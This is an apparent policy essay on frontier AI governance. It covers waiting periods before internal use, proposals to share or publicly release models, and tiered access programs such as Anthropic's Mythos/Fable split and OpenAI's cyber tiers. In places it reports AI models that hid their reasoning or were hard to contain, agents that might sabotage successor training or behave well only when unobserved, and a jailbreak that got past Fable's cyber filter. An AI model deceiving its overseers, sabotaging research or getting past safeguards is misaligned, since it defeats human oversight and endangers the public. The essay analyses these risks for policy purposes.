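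Whether sharing discourages a company from building a better model depends on how much of the reward comes from beating rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better research model costs $10 billion to build and brings in $6 billion from customers and $8 billion from the lead it gives over other developers. A company would build it for the $14 billion total. If sharing eliminated the $8 billion, the company wouldn't build it, because the remaining $6 billion wouldn't cover the cost. But if customers would pay $12 billion, the company would build the model even with sharing, and its rivals would use it to move faster too.

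The proposal concedes that sharing would remove only one of the reasons to build coding models, since they also earn developers enormous revenue, as Anthropic's growth shows. It also concedes that sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race. Having more companies near the front would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown later.

Unequal computing power is another weakness, because the company that can run the most copies of the shared model still gains the most from automating research. In the example, DeepMind wins because it has complementary data. A rival without data, chips or money might have access to a model that is the best AI researcher in the world but be unable to afford to run it.

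Enforcement would be difficult too. Regulators would have to decide which companies qualify, stop developers from giving rivals a weakened version, and prevent them from charging excessive prices. Developers could also dispute when internal use begins. According to the proposal, checking any rule on internal models takes more technical skill than the US government has. Even so, checking whether a rival's researchers can use the same model looks easier than monitoring every data center or enforcing the AI Futures Project's plan for developers to publish all their research.

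### Letting everyone but the leader use it

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, proposed something stricter in a June 2026 thread quoted in Willison (2026). The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no company could gain a dangerous advantage. He thought Anthropic had done the opposite of what was safe by using its best model for its own research while obstructing others. Howard doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement himself, but he argued that a company that says it wants to should follow his proposal.

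Barring the leading company from using its best model to develop a better one would stop it from pulling further ahead that way, but wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. The second-placed company could use the top model to build a better one. That company would then be the leader and have to stop, and a third could overtake it in the same way.

The economics researcher Parker Whitfill has described how a follower could use the leader's own model to overtake it. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9, taking the lead without having paid for the two earlier steps. The example suggests that the first company to automate its research may just be paying for work that lets a competitor overtake it, although people often assume that the first company to do so will win for good.

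This works only if the leader lets competitors use GPT-8 for research. The leader could instead keep the model internal and sell weaker or narrower ones. It could also limit how much outsiders can use GPT-8, which would hinder their research because AI research takes a lot of computation. Fable's research safeguards are a third option. Whitfill's point therefore implies that leaders have a strong commercial motive to withhold their best models, and regulation can remove that motive only by binding all the important competitors at once.

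### American and Chinese rivals

Sharing with domestic rivals is most likely to slow a race if every leading company has to share, the companies have similar amounts of computing power, and they gain from automating research mainly by beating one another. It is more likely to intensify the race if only the leader shares, or if recipients can use the shared model to overtake the leader and then keep their own models private. A US law could at least require every American developer to share in return, and courts could punish cheating.

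Whether sharing speeds up or slows the race may depend on when it begins. Rivals can do research faster as soon as they gain access, while the weaker incentive to invest affects projects that may take many months to pay off. If AI is only a year from fully automating research, rivals' faster research could matter more than any projects companies decide not to fund. A sharing rule is therefore much more attractive well before AI reaches that point than just before.

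Different rivals also benefit from different kinds of access. A rich American developer whose own model is near the frontier probably gains little from distilling another developer's model, but it has the chips to run a great many AI researchers. A Chinese developer short of chips can do less with an AI research assistant and more with distillation, which lets it copy results that took another developer a great deal of computing power to produce. Limiting the volume of use and hiding the model's reasoning therefore matter more for Chinese rivals, and rules about research use matter more for American ones.

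China might welcome a sharing agreement, since followers have the most to gain. The US would have to check that Chinese developers were giving American researchers the same models their own staff used, and that they had no better ones in reserve. If it couldn't, it would give up part of its lead and get little in return. Enmity is probably higher between the two countries than between two companies in San Francisco, and in the race model, higher enmity makes a developer with the same lead take less care over safety.

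A sharing rule that covered only American companies would let Chinese developers keep automating their research in private. The September proposal accepts this drawback on the grounds that the race is mainly between American companies. That premise is more plausible while Chinese developers are months behind and short of chips than it would be if they caught up.

These concerns are a weak argument against giving auditors or safety researchers access. They don't train competing frontier models, and a developer can cap their use far below what the known distillation campaigns needed. The risk of helping Chinese rivals comes mostly from general release, because anyone with a working account can collect the model's answers, and from published weights, which a competitor can study and train on without asking the developer.

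## Release pressure and the time for safety testing

Before releasing a model to the public, a developer has to find out what dangerous things the model can do, build safeguards against them and check that the safeguards work. Competition gives developers a reason to rush this work, and a law requiring early release could give them another. But a law could also require developers to finish the work before their own staff use the model for research, so that delays would hold back insiders too.

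### From the end of training to release

Safety testing usually begins with capability tests, which check, for example, whether the model can write working exploits or guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Testers often use a helpful-only version of the model, because a refusal might hide an ability that a criminal could later unlock. The results show how strong the safeguards have to be.

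Engineers then build the filters, many of which are classifiers like those on Fable. Tuning a classifier takes time because stricter settings catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work. Testers attack the finished safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them), and outside evaluators look for problems the company missed. The developer fixes what they find and has to test again, because the fix may have failed or broken something else.

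Some of these steps can overlap, but testers cannot try to break a filter until it has been built. If a company has set a release date, an early delay leaves less time for outside evaluation and the final fixes. Suppose the company allows 30 days and expects the filters to take 15. If they take 25, five days are left for the remaining work instead of 15.

Hiring more testers helps only up to a point. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that arise in swarms of agents, over long tasks or from a model's memory. A week-long task takes a week even if a thousand copies of the test run at once, so in ten days a tester can watch a model do the task from start to finish, but can't then fix a problem and watch the whole task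 again.

Rare failures are hard to find with a limited number of tests. If a safeguard fails once in 100,000 harmful requests, testers who try 10,000 have only about a 10% chance of seeing it fail. Criminals who make a million such requests would get past it about ten times.

The time developers have taken before release ranges from two weeks for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to about seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Neither figure measures testing alone, since OpenAI also did further training in that time and Z.ai may have started on its safeguards earlier.

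Tests just before release can also come too late to stop an employee from misusing the model months earlier, or an AI agent from misbehaving during training. The hack of Hugging Face, which Mills attributes to unreleased AI models, is evidence that a model can harm outsiders before the public can use it. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

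### What Anthropic delayed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

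Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The added staff could help as much as the extra weeks, since a bigger team can build and attack more safeguards in the same time.

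Pausing release protects the public from misuse, but it also widens the gap between the models staff can use and those the public can use if staff keep using the new ones. Limiting internal use narrows the gap. Under Anthropic's most general limit, which is experimental, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. During the wait, staff can still use the model for other work, including safety research.

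Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published median estimates of how long these waits would delay AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of results are not independent.

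| Wait before each new model can help with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than one wait because each late model delays the next. But it is much shorter than the sum of all the waits, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly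 low.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposed that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress ceased during each wait. Even then, people would gain only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which lets research continue, is less than half that. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

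A 14-day wait helps testing more than these figures suggest. It is long enough to find some serious faults before a model starts work on its successor, and Lifland thinks it is also useful practice for longer waits. But it is too short to check how a model behaves on tasks that take weeks.

### Patel's 90-day rule

Amodei's wait would let a developer keep its new model secret throughout. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI, proposed an amendment on 2 December. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no developer be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry. He thinks it would show the public and governments what AI can do, reduce racing, prevent the leading company from gaining too much power, and help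 developers improve alignment.

Developers would have to release only the models they wanted to use for building better ones. They could take as long as they needed to make a model honest and build its safeguards. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to get ahead while American companies waited. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public.

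Patel expects developers to release less and less without such a rule. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't improve the next one. The developer has to build classifiers and interfaces, set up secure services with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. New releases might also provoke a public backlash if each one threatened more jobs. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first may decide that serving current customers isn't worth the effort.

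Developers already appear to use much of their computing power themselves. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The firm also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude.

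### What starts the clock

The effects of an early-release law would depend heavily on its wording. If it required release within 30 days of the end of training, a developer that needed 60 days for its safeguards would have to release a half-tested model or break the law. If the 30 days began with the first internal use, the developer could test for a month before its staff started using the model, then finish in the following month. Patel's rule sets no deadline for release, so a developer that needs longer can take more time, but its own research has to wait.

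Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and needs 60 days to prepare it for release. Anthropic's 14-day policy would let the developer use the model for capabilities research from 15 January, and Amodei's proposed law would allow this research from a date between 2 March and 1 April. Under Patel's rule, the public would get the model on 2 March and the research could begin on 31 May.

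Now suppose the developer rushes and releases the model after 30 days. Under Patel's rule, its research could begin on 1 May, a month sooner. Under Amodei's law, rushing would not let research begin any sooner, because the wait doesn't depend on how long the release work takes. Each extra day of testing under Patel's rule therefore delays research as well as sales. The rule would delay internal use, but it could also lead developers to shorten their tests unless a regulator required a minimum testing time.

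The alternative in annawang's post sets a minimum time for testing. A developer would have to test each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything but safety tests. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. It would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so that nobody could swap in a different version later. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because having to stop would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

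Rushing gains nothing under this plan either, at least until the fixed period ends. Because the plan doesn't require release, it exposes the public to no extra misuse, but it also doesn't give outsiders the capabilities that insiders have.

### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

Patel argues that a developer that can't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it to build its successor, which Patel considers the most dangerous thing people will ever do. Patel compares keeping such a model inside the company to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. Agents doing AI research could corrupt the next model's training data or leave flaws in the sealed environments meant to contain it.

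This argument is strong when the developer fears the model itself. The employees who spoke to Mills described models that were hard to contain and sometimes hid their reasoning. Withholding such a model from customers does not stop it from sabotaging the company's research.

The argument is weaker when the developer's concern is misuse by users. A model that faithfully does whatever anyone asks could help a criminal make a biological weapon, but its obedience would make it easier to supervise in a laboratory. If one person in a million would try to build such a weapon, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a staff of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including one. Anthropic could also monitor its staff much more closely than it can monitor the public. It paused general release because its misuse classifiers were weak, so the pause doesn't show that its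 models were unsafe for research.

Obedience is no protection, however, against an executive who plans to seize power and can switch off the monitoring.

Patel could also accept that internal use is less likely to go wrong but reply that the harm would be far greater if it did. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of misuse that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths. A 0.01% chance of an uncontrollable successor that kills all eight billion people means 800,000. Internal use would then cause 80 times as many expected deaths, despite being 100 times less likely to end in disaster. How far this comparison holds depends on the real probabilities and death tolls, which nobody knows.

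Unlike internal use, public release also exposes a model to distillation. Under Patel's rule, a foreign company could begin copying a model three months before its developer could use the model to build a better one. Refusing requests for help with AI research wouldn't prevent the copying, because distillers can learn from answers about other subjects.

### Are the safeguards the same?

Patel also argues that the safety problems a developer has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before trusting a model to build its successor. A monitor that can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon is unlikely to catch many agents colluding inside a data center.

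Both uses require a model that doesn't deceive people, monitors that detect dangerous behavior, and good security for the weights. But a public misuse filter screens for malicious people using a cooperative model, while an internal monitor may have to detect a malicious model even when its user is honest. A classifier trained to recognize questions about viruses might be useless for detecting a few lines of sabotaged code, and a good code monitor might miss those questions.

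Some safety problems are easier to solve when a model is used only inside the company that developed it. The developer could block all biology questions from agents that do AI research and lose very little, but blocking them for the public would make the model much less useful to doctors and students. False alarms are also easier to handle when there are fewer requests. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, a million internal requests a day would produce 1,000 false alarms, which a team of reviewers could check, while a billion public requests a day would produce a million.

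A developer could therefore have good enough safeguards for internal research and still need months to prepare a public release. Patel's rule would hold up its research for those months whether or not the research was safe. Patel would probably welcome the delay anyway, since the essay argues that work that slows recursive self-improvement is good for humanity even when it's bad for the company.

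### What 90 days of public use would reveal

Millions of people will try things that no testing team has thought of, and some will publish what goes wrong. AdamYedidia, who would prefer to stop frontier progress altogether, was largely persuaded by Patel but doubted that a period of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model was safe for self-improvement.

This doubt is well founded. Ordinary users don't give a model access to its successor's training data, so the model has no chance to corrupt that data. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, the public can't observe the work that the 90 days are meant to make safer. A model that can distinguish public use from such research might also behave well until it gets a chance to misbehave.

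A warning sign during public use would be much stronger evidence of danger than a clean record would be of safety. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage research, and that 90 days of public use would reveal a warning sign in 30% of models that would do this and 5% of those that wouldn't. A warning sign would raise the chance of sabotage from 20% to 60%, but a clean record would lower it only to about 16%. A clean record is weak evidence of safety whenever most dangerous models would also have one.

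Patel's rule would help limit the concentration of power even if a model weren't proven safe. Legislators, journalists and rival companies would know roughly what the leading developer's best research model could do before that developer built another. But insiders could still use a version with fewer safeguards, so the rule would do more to end secrecy than to give everyone equal access.

### Who decides when a model is ready

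A developer eager to start the 90 days might release a model with poor safeguards, or offer it only at a price almost nobody would pay. A law would have to define public release and specify how similar the public and internal versions must be.

It would also have to specify who can use the new model for research during the wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that restrict only the developer from rules that restrict outsiders too. If only the developer had to wait, rivals could overtake it, as in Whitfill's example. If public models refused frontier research, as Patel suggests, nearly everyone would have to wait, possibly including safety researchers.

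Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases and internal use when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland expects bitter arguments over individual decisions but still supports this, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

Government approval may not provide much protection, though. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to let work continue, so they would probably approve some dangerous models. A fixed wait avoids this problem because an auditor only has to check that the time has passed, but the developer can then use the model whether or not it is safe.

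## Levels of access between secrecy and public release

A developer can use a waiting period to control when outsiders get a model. It can also choose who gets the model, which abilities they can use, which safeguards stay on, and who monitors their use. These five choices allow many arrangements between secrecy and public release.

A bank might get access to a model's hacking capabilities months before the public does, with every request logged. A safety researcher might get the same model without filters, but only for tests. A developer that logs requests can use looser filters, because it can catch some misuse afterwards. Publishing the weights means giving up both the filters and the logs.

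Monitoring usually means the developer watches its customers, which helps against misuse. To limit the developer's own insiders, someone outside the company also has to see how they use the model.

### From staged release to tiers of users

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release mainly delayed public access to the full model. Once anyone could download it, OpenAI couldn't have taken it back if misuse had appeared later.

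OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and in 2020 began letting approved users send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. Toby Shevlane named this approach in a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*. The developer lets people use the model without giving them a copy, so it can permit safe uses, block dangerous ones and change the rules later. For most frontier models, structured access replaced staged release of the weights.

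In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, described a gradient of ways to release a model. It runs from fully closed to fully open, with gradual release, hosted services, programming interfaces and downloadable weights in between. The gradient improved on arguing about "open" and "closed", but it gives each model a single position. By 2026 developers were offering the same model to different people with different safeguards, so one model could have several positions at once.

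### Five groups of recipients

Limiting access to a few dozen safety researchers and auditors exposes a model to the fewest people, but often in its most dangerous form, because many tests need a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Some researchers also want to write the start of the model's answer and see how it continues. Someone who stole one of these accounts would bypass every filter.

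Auditors can learn what a model can do and might find a hidden loyalty, so insiders are no longer the only ones who know. But auditors can't stop anyone from acting, and they usually depend on the developer's consent. A METR employee guessed that if a developer denied METR the access it needed to an unannounced model, METR would complain privately and wait until the model's release to complain publicly. METR might therefore never complain publicly about a model that was never released, though the employee thought it would tell the government about an imminent catastrophic risk.

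Defenders of critical systems are a much larger group, with hundreds of organizations and probably thousands of users. Any of those users could exploit a flaw instead of reporting it. But once a flaw is patched, neither criminals nor the developer's insiders can exploit it. The insiders keep their advantage in weapons, politics and AI research, and in hacking any organization that wasn't given access, such as a small town's water company.

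Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders by selling them a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches. Customers can't write their own prompts for the scan, so a malicious one can't simply ask for an exploit. But they also learn little about the model's other abilities, which makes this the least useful kind of access for checking the developer. The scan reports also describe unpatched flaws, so attackers would still have reason to steal them.

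Davidson and colleagues would extend access to the executive and the legislature, including members of several parties. An opposition party could then anticipate a president's constitutional maneuvers with advice as good as the president's. This check fails if the president's staff control the accounts and can close them, or if legislators have nobody who knows how to use the model, and it is weaker when one party controls both branches. Officials could also use a model to look for damaging information about their opponents, and foreign spies would target their accounts.

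Public access with safeguards brings in journalists, local governments, small charities and others whom no selection committee would think of. It removes much of the insiders' advantage in planning and persuasion if the public model is nearly as good as the internal one. Insiders keep their advantage in whatever the filters block. Criminals can look for jailbreaks, and competitors can try distillation. Strict filters also block honest users.

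Publishing a model's weights also lets anyone remove its filters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it. License terms are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

Published weights are the most secure form of access for a critic of the developer, because the developer can't cut off anyone who has them. Insiders still have newer models and more computers. Özcan and colleagues note that many "open" developers keep their training data and code private. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine both for signs of a secret loyalty, so auditors need more than the published weights. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on evidence that a developer can manage the risks of each model.

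### Forethought's advice for each capability

To their advice on who should have each capability, Davidson and colleagues add candidate rules that they call preliminary.

They would restrict military capabilities the most. A private company should not research weapons that could enable a coup without government supervision, and a government project should answer to both the executive and the legislature. Companies and outside auditors should test whether models are becoming dangerously good at military research. Skill at AI research might be an early warning sign, because models will probably acquire it first and could then improve quickly at everything else.

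Cyber capabilities should go first to people securing the developers' own systems, the armed forces, and the organizations that oversee developers. Within an AI company, these defenders should not include executives or the staff who shape a model's behavior after its initial training, since those people are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in the model. Several parties should watch the defenders until they have verifiably patched each flaw, and only then should the capabilities be shared more widely.

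For AI research, the recipients should include employees on several teams, auditors and government AI safety institutes. No team or group of executives should have much stronger capabilities than everyone else, whether through a better model or more computing power. Rules against misuse are hard to write here because a researcher who trains a model with a secret loyalty may be testing whether auditors can find it. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing such work but logging it and comparing it with the researcher's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it. Projects that use a lot of computing power would face stricter checks.

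Making strategic advice public seems to pose little danger, except perhaps for persuasion so powerful that it would destabilize society if everyone had it. A developer that withholds a strategic capability should still share it with a broad group that includes journalists, academics and foreign officials. People who can't use a powerful capability should at least be able to see logs of how others use it.

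These rules are easiest to apply to a model with one skill, but general-purpose models acquire skills that nobody specifically taught them. For example, Anthropic asked its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. The models beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. A developer therefore can't rely on keeping a dangerous skill out of a model by not training for it.

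The alternative is to filter requests, but one request can involve several capabilities. A campaign that asks how to protect its email from foreign hackers needs both strategic and cyber advice. A filter loose enough to allow this request may also let an attacker through, while a strict one blocks some strategic advice that should be public. Criminals can also get around the division between capabilities by getting a general plan from a public model and the exploit from an open-weight one.

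### One model as Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to partners in Project Glasswing as Mythos 5.

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen requests to Fable. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, and in those sessions the public had effectively the same model as Anthropic's chosen partners.

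That average hides large differences between users. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most biology and chemistry requests instead of Fable, so a biologist got much less from Fable than a lawyer did. Anthropic accepted these broad filters to release Fable sooner, and planned to let a small number of biologists use a version without them.

Anthropic explained the design of the cyber filter in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Requests range from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with an ambiguous zone between. The filter blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier model's, which added protection but also blocked more legitimate programming work.

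Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behavior, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they do much harm. It therefore began retaining records of all use of both models for 30 days each.

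The arrangement lasted three days before the US government intervened. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique had given access only to routine defensive work. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack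 they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. On that scale, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability.

The government allowed Mythos 5 back before Fable. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe a 26 June letter that permitted its release to "certain trusted partners" but mentioned no change to the restrictions on Fable. The controls on Fable ended on 30 June. For a few days, some organizations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable. Officials apparently trusted vetting users more than filtering their requests.

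The pair follows Forethought's advice most closely on strategy, because the public gets nearly the whole model, although a Forethought researcher found that Fable blocked some strategy work too. It also gives cyber skills to defenders first. It follows the advice least closely on AI research, where Fable's restrictions hindered outsiders while Anthropic's own staff could continue that work.

### What changed by December 2026

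Anthropic still divides its best model in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. It reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Anthropic also reported that the filters in Fable 5.1, an intermediate version, produced fewer false alarms than those in Fable 5 had at launch.

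In October, Anthropic made a larger change to who could get past the filters, reorganizing its program for security professionals into three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
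| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days, whereas Glasswing requires an invitation. The higher tiers require staff background checks and the use of devices that the organization controls. All three tiers forbid extortion and physical damage, and they cover only an organization's own security work unless Anthropic separately approves work for customers. The caps on users per organization limit the damage from one careless organization but not the size of the program. A hundred organizations with 75 users each would have 7,500 people writing exploits.

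The tiers also cover the cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which need safeguards too because each new generation catches up with the previous generation's restricted model. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, above the 78.3% Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1. A filter that sends dangerous requests to a weaker model gives less protection as the weaker model improves.

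Biologists have a separate verification program. If Anthropic gives its next model to vetted organizations during its pause on general releases, they will have a model like Mythos with no generally released counterpart like Fable.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI put more weight on users' identity from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was focusing less on restricting its models and more on checking who used them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Glasswing had about 50 partners at the time.

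By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differed. The ordinary version refused to write code to exploit a published flaw and offered defensive help instead. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a harmless server to test it on, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, carried out that request.

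Like Mythos 5, GPT-5.5-Cyber gave vetted users more help because it refused fewer requests. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model.

In August OpenAI reorganized its tiers as Daybreak. It recommends Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models for defensive work, to most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, whereas OpenAI described the safeguards as "tailored". Both descriptions can be true, because a model may still refuse some requests after its developer turns off the filters around it.

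OpenAI introduced the newest restricted model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The company says it trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the researcher's limits, which makes it more than a permissive copy of an existing model. According to OpenAI's results, given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and turned 948 of them into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated its cyber capabilities "Critical" and first offered it to only some Daybreak Red customers.

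Giving a restricted model extra training limits what a jailbreak of the public model can expose. A universal jailbreak of Fable would give a criminal the hacking skills of Mythos, because the two are the same model, whereas a jailbreak of OpenAI's public model would not provide whatever GPT-6 Cyber gained from extra training. But the public then has a poorer idea of what the restricted model can do. A journalist using Fable can at least observe the same general intelligence at work on other subjects.

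In other respects, the two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic now verifies individuals as well as inviting organizations, and OpenAI reserves its most dangerous model for a small group. Because both companies decide who qualifies, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) describes selective access as a new center of power in the industry.

### Can defenders check the developer?

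Supporters of public release can object that these programs provide few of its benefits. A company that uses Mythos to patch its software cannot find out whether someone at Anthropic is misusing the same model.

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners for the importance of their software, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A safety research group would not have qualified on that basis, even with perfect security. Scanning a bank's code also does not reveal who has planted a loyalty in a model or what an executive has asked the model to do.

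Patching weakens insiders in one respect, because they can't use a flaw that no longer exists, but this benefit depends on giving defenders a model close to the best internal one. Suppose an insider's model can find 100 exploitable flaws in a military supplier's systems. If the supplier has the same model and fixes 90 of them, ten remain. But if insiders have a newer model that finds another 50, they have 60 to choose from.

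The Amazon episode is better evidence for public access as a check on developers than for Glasswing. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, and its researchers' findings led the government to act within days of the launch, but the weakness they found was in Fable, which anyone could test. The episode also concerned the safeguards on customers and gave no information about how insiders behave.

The objection is therefore strongest for a model that only defenders can use, as Mythos Preview was from April to June. It is weaker when the public gets the same model with a few subjects blocked, because critics can then use most of it without asking permission. They still can't investigate the blocked subjects well. Of these, AI research matters most for detecting hidden loyalties.

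Adding people whose job is to check the developer would add little misuse risk. Fifty auditors and legislative staff would enlarge a program of 5,000 users by 1%, and if they were as trustworthy as the other users, they would raise its misuse risk by about 1%. They would need the unfiltered model, enough computing power to use it properly, and protection against losing access for publishing unfavorable findings. They would also need logs of the company's own use to catch misuse by insiders, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programs are not designed to provide.

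## Disclosing capabilities without sharing them

An auditor can read test results, safety reports, records of computing power and logs of how a company's staff use a model without being able to use the model. Outsiders could therefore learn what a company's internal models can do and what the company does with them. This would add no users who could misuse the models and no accounts that thieves could steal.

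Sometimes people can protect themselves from an AI capability just by knowing it exists. In 2025, METR gave the example of image generators that can make a photorealistic picture of anything. People who know such a model exists can be suspicious of a shocking photograph even if they have never used the model.

### What developers could disclose, and to whom

The more detailed the information, the fewer people can safely have it. The table gives one way of dividing it up.

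| Information | What outsiders could learn | Danger of disclosing it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
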